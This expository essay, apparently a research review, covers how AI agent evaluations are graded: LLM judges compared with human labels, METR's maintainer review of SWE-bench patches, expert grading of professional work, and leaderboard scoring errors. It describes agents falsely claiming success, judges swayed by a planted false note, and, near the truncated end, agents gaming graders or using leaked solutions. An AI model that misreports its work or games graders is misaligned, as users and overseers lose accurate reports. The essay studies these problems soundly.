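Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels from people. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They had the same instructions, criteria and lists of database changes as the judge, so a disagreement couldn't come from one side having more information. If neither the judge nor the people see the end state, however, a confident agent could fool both.

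### How to measure a judge's errors

Suppose people and a judge grade the same 100 runs:

| | People say success | People say failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says success | 32 | 13 | 45 |
| Judge says failure | 8 | 47 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 79 runs. Researchers also report four other statistics:

- Precision is the share of the judge's passes that really were successes, here 32/45 or 71%.
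- Recall is the share of real successes that the judge passed, here 32/40 or 80%.
- Cohen's kappa (κ) is a chance-corrected measure of agreement, which is 0 if the two agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree.
- AUROC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

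A judge that handed out its 45 passes at random would agree with these people 51% of the time (0.45 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.60). Kappa is therefore

κ = (0.79 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.57

Raw agreement can be misleading when most runs have the same outcome. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on 62 τ-bench runs, of which about 16% succeeded. The best judge was right 77% of the time, but a judge that marked every run a failure would have been right 84% of the time. The best judge's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09.

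Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If only ten of the 100 runs above had succeeded, and the judge had made mistakes at the same rates, it would have passed eight successful runs and about 20 failed ones. Its precision would have dropped from 71% to 29%.

### AgentRewardBench

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of judges for web agents. It contains 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models, which attempted tasks from five benchmarks. Experts labelled every trajectory, and the researchers compared 12 judges with those labels. The most precise judge had 69.8% precision, so about three in ten of the trajectories it judged successful were failures.

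The judges tended to accept what the agents wrote. In one task, a user asked for the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the shopping cart and stopped, but the judge concluded that the agent had bought it. In another, an agent opened the wrong product page and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this.

The benchmarks' own rule-based graders had the opposite problem. They were more precise, at 83.8%, but their recall was only 55.9%, so they rejected 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful. One agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence and failed because the rule accepted only the name. On WebArena, the three methods gave these success rates:

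| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge gave every agent a higher score than the experts did, while the rules gave every agent a lower one. Both also ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, although the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead.

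The expert labels are open to dispute too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 runs that the experts had labelled successes and judged eight to be failures under their own guidelines.

Newer models are more cautious about judging a run successful. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) repeated part of the test on 292 runs. General-purpose language models had a precision of 77% to 89% but a recall of only 35% to 65%, so even the best missed about a third of the successes. They received only shortened text and no screenshots, which may explain some of the misses. Training a model specifically to judge seems to help. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.935 on AgentRewardBench for such a model.

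### How well do recent judges agree with people?

Agreement is often high for agents that operate phones. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on 89% of 128 runs, with a κ of 0.77. In *iPrefBench* (2026), they agreed on 95.7% of individual rubric criteria, with a κ of 0.89. *EVIDENT* (2026), which checked whether an agent's answer was both right and supported by what it had seen on the screen, found 88% to 92% agreement for three judges. Most disagreements were about the supporting evidence rather than whether the task had succeeded.

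*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these phone studies, used 931 labelled runs. It tested six judging methods with each of five models, and the resulting 30 judges were right between 76% and 91% of the time. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.4% of the runs before discussing them, so the best judges did about as well as could be expected. A simple method that showed the model 48 screenshots from the run did as well as more elaborate ones.

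The choice of judge could still move an agent by up to 13 places in a ranking. Some models were much stricter than others. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such runs were successes that the judges rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were failures that the judges accepted.

An evaluator can combine judges and adjust the strictness by changing how many must pass a run. With GPT-5-mini, requiring at least three of the six methods to pass a run gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Requiring five raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%.

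Judges do much worse on some other kinds of work. *SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 203 runs from fields such as finance, robotics and office work, in which agents had to follow detailed instructions and produce files. Judges were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes they passed and the share of failures they rejected, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 48%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59%. The published rates imply that Claude passed 43 of the 47 successes, but also 124 of the 156 failures.

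The labels in this study came from automatic checks rather than people, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be faults in the checks. However, it seems unlikely that such faults explain most of the 124 mistakes.

### When the agent says it has finished

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false successes, in which the agent fails but claims to have done the job. These runs should worry an airline most, because if an agent wrongly says that it has refunded $686, the customer has no reason to complain until the money doesn't arrive.

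Advani took 9,876 τ²-Bench runs by eight models from the benchmark's public leaderboard, of which 1,730 had failed the benchmark's own check. A program sorted the failures by the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I'm unable to" counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as unclear.

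| Tasks | Failed runs | Claimed success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Most airline runs succeeded, so 45% of failures is about one in ten airline runs. The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen's reasoning often explained why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

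In the telecom tasks, the customer can also operate the phone and check whether the problem is fixed. This may discourage false claims, but only one set of tasks works this way, and it differs from the others in many other ways.

Advani then asked five models to tell false successes from true ones. Each judge read the runs in several forms, and an AUROC of 0.5 would mean that it was guessing:

| Judge | Full run | Without the last message | Without any of the agent's messages | With the task's specification |
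|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not tested |

Asking the judges to use a checklist or review the run turn by turn didn't help much either, and no configuration exceeded 0.65. This is compatible with the high agreement in the phone studies, because Advani's test leaves out the easy cases, such as runs where the agent reports that it failed. A judge can do well on an ordinary mix of runs by noticing those reports.

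### Why were the judges fooled?

Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent did the work. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges gave failure scores that averaged 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent said it had failed than when it claimed success, regardless of the actual outcome.

The closing message is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because removing it helped only four of the five judges, and only a little. Removing everything the agent wrote didn't work any better overall, so the judges also had trouble working out from the tool calls whether the agent had done the right thing. Giving them the list of expected actions didn't solve this.

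If the runs were graded with the faulty answer keys that τ²-Bench's designers later corrected, some of the "false successes" may also have been real successes, and a judge would have been right to pass them.

Advani repeated the study with coding agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps for email, music, shopping and the like. In 76% of the failed runs where the agent reported a status, it reported success. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and every run in that test was a failure. A perfect judge would have said no every time and had an AUROC of 0.5, so the best judge's AUROC of 0.54 is little evidence of how well judges work.

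### A word counter that beat the judges

Advani also trained simple classifiers based on how often words and pairs of words appear in a run. On τ²-Bench tasks that weren't in its training data, one of them reached an AUROC of 0.83. If a company used this classifier to pick the most suspicious 10% of runs for human review, it would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. About half of the runs it picked would be false alarms.

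The comparison favours the classifier in two ways. It learned from labelled runs, while the judges had no examples. False successes also contain phrases like "has been processed" by definition, while true successes don't have to, so the classifier might partly be recognising the phrases Advani used to make the labels. Removing the 30 most important words and phrases hardly changed its results, which suggests it wasn't relying on just a few of them. A person checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

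The classifier transfers poorly to domains it wasn't trained on. Its AUROC was only about 0.7 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. An airline with some labelled runs could train one to monitor its own agent, but the classifier would be a poor grader for a new benchmark.

The judges were also fairly old. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better.

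### Letting the judge look for itself

One remedy is to let the judge check the agent's claims. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses its title as the term for a judge that bases its verdict on explicit checks, such as opening a file or querying a database. In the flight case, such a judge would look up the reservation and the refund.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with and without tools on 516 runs. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's F1, which combines precision and recall, from 59 to 72, and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64 to 77. The gains depended heavily on the task. GPT-5-mini's F1 rose from 45 to 76 on presentation slides, but by less than two points on database tasks.

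*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds strict rules about evidence. After the agent stops, the judge looks around the computer, writes a rubric from the user's instruction, and checks each requirement against the files, databases or screen. The judge can use an agent's statement that it has saved a note to decide where to look, but not as proof that the note exists. If the evidence is inconclusive, the judge abstains.

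| Benchmark | Failures passed by an ordinary judge | Failures passed by VeriCUA | Runs on which VeriCUA reached a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% |

VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion. Some of the improvement comes from abstentions, which Sun and colleagues count as fails. But abstaining doesn't explain all of it, because on AndroidWorld VeriCUA recognised 88% of the real successes, compared with 70% for the ordinary judge. The reference labels came from the benchmarks' own graders, which are often wrong on OSWorld.

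Tools alone may not make a judge accurate. In the study by Han and colleagues, a Claude judge with access to the files had a balanced accuracy of 57%, hardly better than without access. Written guidance on what to inspect, which the researchers refined using the judge's mistakes on other tasks, raised this to 63%.

A judge can also find the right evidence and then ignore it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four tool-using judges a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note reversed up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database but still marked the run as failed. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and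 then deferred to the note.

The judge reversed about one in ten correct verdicts even when the remark it saw came from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the run. Evaluators should therefore keep earlier verdicts and reviewers' comments out of the judge's prompt.

### Do detailed rubrics help?

A rubric breaks a vague question about success into smaller ones, but a model that writes its own rubric can introduce new errors. Rosset and colleagues found that models often added requirements the user had never stated. When a model wrote and applied the rubric in one step, it also tended to choose criteria that suited what the agent had done. Their judge, the Universal Verifier, therefore writes the rubric from the task alone, before it receives the run.

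The Universal Verifier then picks out the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and gives them more weight than the agent's claims. On two sets of web tasks, it wrongly passed 1% and 8% of failed attempts, while an older judge from the WebVoyager benchmark passed 45% and 60%. Its agreement with human labels, measured by κ, was 0.64 and 0.58, and on the second set people agreed with each other about as well. But the verifier also rejected nearly a third of the successes on each set, so it would make most agents look worse than they are.

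Switching the WebVoyager judge to a stronger model, GPT-5.2, didn't achieve the same result on its own. The judge passed only 10% of the failures on the first set, but it rejected 44% of the successes, up from 24%.

Rubrics can also make judges consistent without making them right. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which includes questions about large software projects, a judge gave the same verdict five times in a row on 99.2% of criteria. Different models agree less, especially on open-ended work. Two judges in *Autorubric* (2026) agreed on only 78.5% of the criteria for research reports, with a κ of 0.53. Clearer wording may not bring judges' verdicts closer to people's. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), after a model rewrote the clauses that judges disagreed about, the judges agreed more with each other but no more with people than before.

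### Model judge or program?

The best argument for model judges is that they are the only practical way to grade some work. No program can check whether a market analysis draws sensible conclusions, and experts can't read every report from every agent. A judge can also accept a good answer that the designers didn't foresee and a program would usually reject. Model judges also make it feasible to test agents on thousands of tasks, because nobody has to write a new check for each one.

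An agent can't pass a program's check just by sounding confident, and anyone can read the code to find out why a run failed. So a program should usually check whatever it can check directly. For a flight refund, the judge then only needs to check what a database comparison can't, such as whether the agent was honest about when the money would arrive.

For that job, the judge should be able to see the end state and the airline's policy. It also needs specific criteria set in advance, such as whether the agent said that the refund takes a week. If it is asked only whether the agent was helpful, it has to decide for itself what counts as helpful.

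The airline also needs to know how often the judge is wrong on the airline's own tasks. It could have people with access to the database label 100 runs that the judge passed and 100 that it failed. If ten of the 100 passes were wrong, the true share of wrong passes would probably be between 5% and 18%. That estimate may be precise enough to detect a large improvement in an agent, but not to choose between two agents whose scores are three points apart. The airline should measure the errors again whenever it changes the judge or tests a very different agent, since a judge that was reliable for one agent may pass too many of another's failed runs.

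## What do human reviewers add, and how far do they agree?

Researchers usually measure the errors of programs and model judges by comparing their verdicts with those of people. People can notice problems that nobody wrote a check for, and a person often decides whether to use an agent's work, so it makes sense to use human judgment as the standard. But human reviewers also make mistakes and disagree with each other. If a reviewer is wrong about one run in ten, a perfect grader will agree with that reviewer only 90% of the time, and the reviewer's mistakes will be counted as the grader's.

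### Would the project accept the patch?

Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to merge into a project's code, can reject a patch that passes all of SWE-bench's tests. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often they would do so.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from autumn 2025, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers who wrote each patch, but they may have recognised some of the human patches or guessed from the style.

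The maintainers either accepted each patch or asked for changes, much as they normally would. They couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones.

For the main result, an agent succeeded only if its patch passed the benchmark's tests and a maintainer accepted it. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 tasks, and they found valid patches for only one task. OpenAI's audit found unfair tests more often, but METR's sample was small and not random.

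On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points lower than the test pass rate after adjusting for how strict the maintainers were, and 34.9 points lower without the adjustment. These figures imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The adjustment is necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by the rate for human patches:

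adjusted rate = agent's acceptance rate / 0.68

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so if they accept 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. An agent would score 100% if the maintainers accepted its patches as often as the human ones. Dividing by the human rate leaves the test pass rate unchanged, because all the human patches passed the tests.

The maintainers rated the human patches, on average, as 90% of the way to being ready to merge, so many of the disagreements were probably about final details. When METR also counted patches rated above 80% as successes, the agents' scores were still about half their test scores.

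It would be a mistake to read the adjusted rate as the share of patches that are really good. That reading assumes the maintainers accept 68% of good patches and never accept a bad one. Suppose they also accept one bad patch in ten. If *q* is the share of good patches, then

0.34 = 0.68*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*)

which gives *q* = 41%, not 50%.

The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so a raw 34% could be adjusted to anything from 63% down to 43%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But even with a baseline of 54%, the average gap between tests and maintainers would be about 15 points, so the main finding seems to hold.

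The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is impossible to tell whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't resolve the issue, had bugs or broke unrelated code, which are ordinary errors that the tests missed. Most of the other rejections were for poor code quality, such as code that was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

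The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its patches didn't solve the problem. They accepted barely more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

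An earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, had a similar result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large software projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the model's patches and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

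METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix those four patches. The original developers took 1.3 hours per task on average, so even a patch that nobody would merge might save time. Both projects also have very high standards, and many others would be less demanding.

### What the maintainer study can't settle

The agents in the March study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. It therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches.

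The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is consistent with no difference.

The results may also be out of date. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down, and it thought the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments might help explain this. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that more recent models seem to speed developers up, although METR no longer considers that kind of trial reliable.

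Agents do better in live projects. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that maintainers had merged 71% of about 33,600 changes that agents submitted on GitHub. They merged 84% of the documentation changes, but only 43% of the changes Copilot submitted. Some of the work was easier than SWE-bench's tasks, so the 71% isn't directly comparable with METR's figures. Being able to revise their changes probably helps agents too. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that agents succeeded when they responded to reviewers' comments and brought their changes closer to what the reviewers expected.

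Merging is an imperfect measure of correctness. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) studied 8,106 fixes by agents and linked rejections to timing and workflow as well as to failed tests and incomplete fixes. For example, a maintainer might close a correct patch because someone else has already fixed the bug.

Maintainers also accept changes that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches in which agents had tried to make software faster. Only 18 met the researchers' standard for an improvement, and nine had no significant benefit or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the patch had helped. Timing the code automatically would have been a better way to judge these patches than human review, because it's hard to tell how fast code runs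 by reading it.

### Experts who grade professional work

Many kinds of professional work have no tests to check whether the work is correct. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as legal memos, sales forecasts and engineering designs. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared an AI model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

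An expert's verdict *H* is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is the average of

1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. By this measure, experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time. Two graders who chose among the three verdicts at random would score 56%, so the experts' agreement was only moderate.

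The automated grader may be further behind the experts than the five-point gap in agreement suggests. If every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and graders make mistakes independently, two experts who are each right 82% of the time would agree about 71% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a grader that agreed with them 66% of the time would be right about 74% of the time, eight points less than an expert. The majority verdict of three such experts would be right 91% of the time, but voting can't remove a bias that all the experts share.

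In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used majority votes of three people to grade AI agents' work on 240 freelance projects, including animations, floor plans and video games. The evaluators compared an agent's work with a paid freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. They also compared agents with each other.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) asked people to score models' answers to questions about business cases. Three people independently scored each of ten sets of answers.

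| Study | What people judged | Agreement between people | Agreement with an automated grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Whether the model's or the human's work was better | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Whether a client would accept the work | 94.4% | not reported |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Which of two agents did better | 56.9% | not reported |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | A percentage score | 46.7% of pairs within ten points | 40% within ten points |

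These percentages measure different things, and the highest is probably the least informative. When Mazeika and colleagues published their study, no agent had succeeded on more than 2.5% of the projects. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time. The 56.9% is well above the 33% expected by chance. Evaluators chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, and most of their disagreements were about whether two agents had tied.

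In the business study, people found 96% of the automated grades acceptable or mainly acceptable, but only 40% of those grades were within ten points of a human's score. Experts are evidently much more likely to accept an automated grade as reasonable than to give a similar grade independently.

### Automated graders that get the level wrong

An automated grader can rank agents correctly and still be far off about how good they are. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported new human-graded results for the Remote Labor Index. The best agent, built on Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8% of the projects.

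The Center also built an automated judge that could open the files in professional software. It set the threshold so that the judge's pass rate for four older models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then tried the judge on two newer models. Human evaluators passed 6.3% of GPT-5.5's work and 8.3% of Opus 4.8's, while the judge passed 17.9% and 18.8%. The judge still ranked the models much as the humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

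One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what a judge can miss. The client asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and didn't match the picture. An evaluator has to open the 3D file and look around to notice this.

Automated graders can also be too harsh. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven models' marks with teaching assistants' marks on up to 56 student projects. On average, every model gave lower marks than the assistants, by 6 to 48 points out of 100. Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, 0.74, but averaged 41 points lower. The models may have been stricter because they had no report of what happened when the code ran, and the assistants may have been too generous.

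An airline deciding whether an agent is good enough to use could have people grade a sample of the agent's work and use those grades to correct the automated scores.

### Is bad style a wrong answer?

A maintainer may reject an agent's patch because the code is clumsy, even though it fixes the bug. By the definition of correctness used so far, this is a failure only if clean code was part of the declared objective. SWE-bench requires a patch that resolves the issue and passes the tests, so a clumsy patch that does both is correct. On this view, many of the quality rejections in METR's study show that a project may need more from a patch than the benchmark required, not that the grades were wrong.

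The opposing view is that every professional request comes with standards that nobody needs to write down. A customer who hires an electrician doesn't have to ask for no bare wires. UK consumer law similarly requires traders to provide services with reasonable care and skill, even if the contract doesn't mention it. An agent working on scikit-learn can also read the existing code to see how the project's developers write.

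When Mazeika and colleagues tried grading with detailed rubrics, they found that some work, particularly in design, met the listed criteria but was still below a professional standard. For example, agents submitted childlike drawings made of basic shapes, which a client wouldn't think to forbid in advance. The researchers therefore switched to asking whether a reasonable client would accept the work.

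The argument from professional standards is convincing where nearly everyone in the profession would agree on the standard. It is weaker for finer points of style, because the maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. Reviewers may also develop their standards as they review (criteria drift). However, METR found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient after seeing several patches for the same issue.

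METR had to decide which unwritten standards to apply. It told the maintainers to ignore missing tests and removed leftover debugging files from the patches, because the agents hadn't been told to write tests or clean up. But it let the maintainers reject patches for poor style, which the benchmark doesn't mention either. Professional developers are normally expected to handle all three. METR's choices were lenient, so a stricter evaluator could have reported a larger gap from the same patches.

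One way to avoid the dispute is to tell the agent the standard. Patwardhan and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to check the layout and accuracy of its work before submitting it. The share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred its work five percentage points more often. Some of the original errors apparently came from a lack of instructions or checking, and those that remained were failures to meet a standard the agent had been given.

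Some standards are easier to show than to describe. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from their workplace, Epoch AI, and graded the results by the standards they use for employees. For one task, Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's charts but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple, clear one. It seems fair to count this against the model, because the examples showed it roughly what Epoch wanted.

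The best models in that study met 65% of the criteria on average, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six newer or competing models met the standard either. An employer can use this result to decide whether to hand over a job completely, but it is less informative about how many of the underlying facts and calculations were right.

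A grading scale can separate logical errors from flaws in presentation. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), two experts grade each university-level mathematical proof where possible, and a third settles disagreements. A proof with a fundamental logical error gets 0.25, while a sound proof with a presentation flaw gets 0.9. A logically complete proof gets full marks even if it takes a different route from the reference solution. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds can count 0.9 as a pass, while a journal editor can send the same proof back for revision.

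## What can make a reported score wrong even when the criteria are sound?

An evaluator can choose a sensible criterion and a good grader and still publish a wrong score. Some runs may never reach the grader, the surrounding software may miscount runs, or an agent may pass without doing the task. These errors are hard to notice because the wrong score usually looks as plausible as the right one.

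### Runs that the grader never saw

HAL, the Princeton leaderboard that hosts τ-bench's airline tasks, ran nine models with each of two scaffolds. The Tool-Calling scaffold is specific to the benchmark, while the Generalist is meant for many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks where the reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist's published success rate was 13 percentage points lower than the Tool-Calling scaffold's. A reader could easily conclude that making an agent general-purpose makes it less accurate.

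*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced the gap to the grader. τ-bench calculates a reward only when a conversation formally ends, either because the agent calls a closing tool, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or because the simulated customer sends a stop signal. But the Generalist often finishes its work, sends one last message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't answer that message with a stop signal, so the grader never compares the databases and the leaderboard records a zero, even if the agent did the task correctly.

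The grader scored 98% of the Tool-Calling runs but only 51% of the Generalist's. Liu replayed the saved actions from the ungraded runs and applied the benchmark's own rule to them, without running any agent again. The Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which put the two scaffolds level overall. Results for five of the models show how much the correction varied:

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all runs graded |
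|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

The Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points. Each of its figures comes from only 40 to 82 runs, so the small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

Most of the gain came from tasks where the right outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that required a change, the Generalist's pass rate rose only from 28% to 33%, though in all 23 of the extra passes the agent itself had made the required change.

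Publishing the graded share would have warned readers. If an agent passes 30% of its runs and the grader never scores another 49%, its success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) has a rule for reporting such a range. If the grader can't score a run even after a repeat, the benchmark publishes one result that counts the run as a failure and another that counts it as a success. The grader scored all 1,080 runs, so the two results were the same. The benchmark also counts a run that exhausts its budget as a failure, but separately records infrastructure faults and runs that never started.

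*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular software repositories for training and evaluating agents. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the main score. Most dropped these runs without a visible count, and others silently included them in the score.

Masters and colleagues also re-scored saved outputs, changing only the reporting rule, and some scores changed by up to 20.9 percentage points. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, the pass rate for the same outputs was 34.2% under one definition of a pass and 13.3% under another.

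### Errors in costs, logs and re-scored runs

Liu found two other faults in HAL's records. In the first, HAL's logging tool sometimes recorded the same model request at two layers of software, and the cost column added both. Costs were exactly double in 70 of the 134 runs with logs and correct in 46. HAL listed one run with Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99. Because only some costs doubled, the cheaper of two agents can look more expensive per success.

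HAL also recorded the grader's actions as the agent's. τ-bench's grader carries out the reference actions in the same simulated environment the agent used, which adds them to the environment's list of actions. HAL saved the whole list as the agent's work. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of these, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete reference solution. A person or model judge who relied on these records would credit the agent with actions it never took.

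Re-scoring old runs with new software can cause errors too. τ²-Bench lets evaluators apply a newer grader to saved trajectories, so that they don't have to run the agents again. Liu tested this on three sets of tasks:

| Tasks | What changed | Effect on old runs |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | The developers corrected the grading code and announced it | Four of 136 pairwise rankings reversed, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
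| Airline | The developers revised the criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks | 77 of 800 verdicts changed, and models' scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points |
| Telecom | The new software misread four old files | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking change was an improvement, and the developers warned that older scores were no longer comparable. They listed the airline changes without such a warning, so someone could unknowingly compare scores based on the old and new criteria.

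The telecom result was wrong because the software failed to recognise the agent type in four files and rebuilt the simulation without the customer's tools. Every replayed customer action then failed, and one score fell from 99% to 17%. The program printed warnings but still returned a score.

HAL's maintainers confirmed their three errors within five weeks and added notes to the leaderboard, but as of early November they had not changed the published figures. Anyone who had already downloaded the records or copied a score wouldn't see the notes.

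Liu audited only two leaderboards, so nobody knows how common such errors are. Liu expects more because many benchmarks grade a run only after it formally ends, log requests at several layers, and change their graders while keeping old results. That seems plausible. Liu still thinks leaderboards are usable as rough guides, since none of these errors changes which generation of models appears stronger.

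### Passes earned without doing the task

The grader may work exactly as designed and still pass an agent that avoided the task. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call this evaluation cheating: the agent exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the designers implemented it. They work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. They divide the cases they found into two categories:

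- In solution contamination, the agent gets access to information that improperly reveals the answer.
- In grader gaming, the agent exploits a weakness in the scoring to earn credit without doing what the task intended.

CAISI searched its past evaluations for both:

| Benchmark | Runs that succeeded through solution contamination | Runs that succeeded through grader gaming |
|---|---|---|
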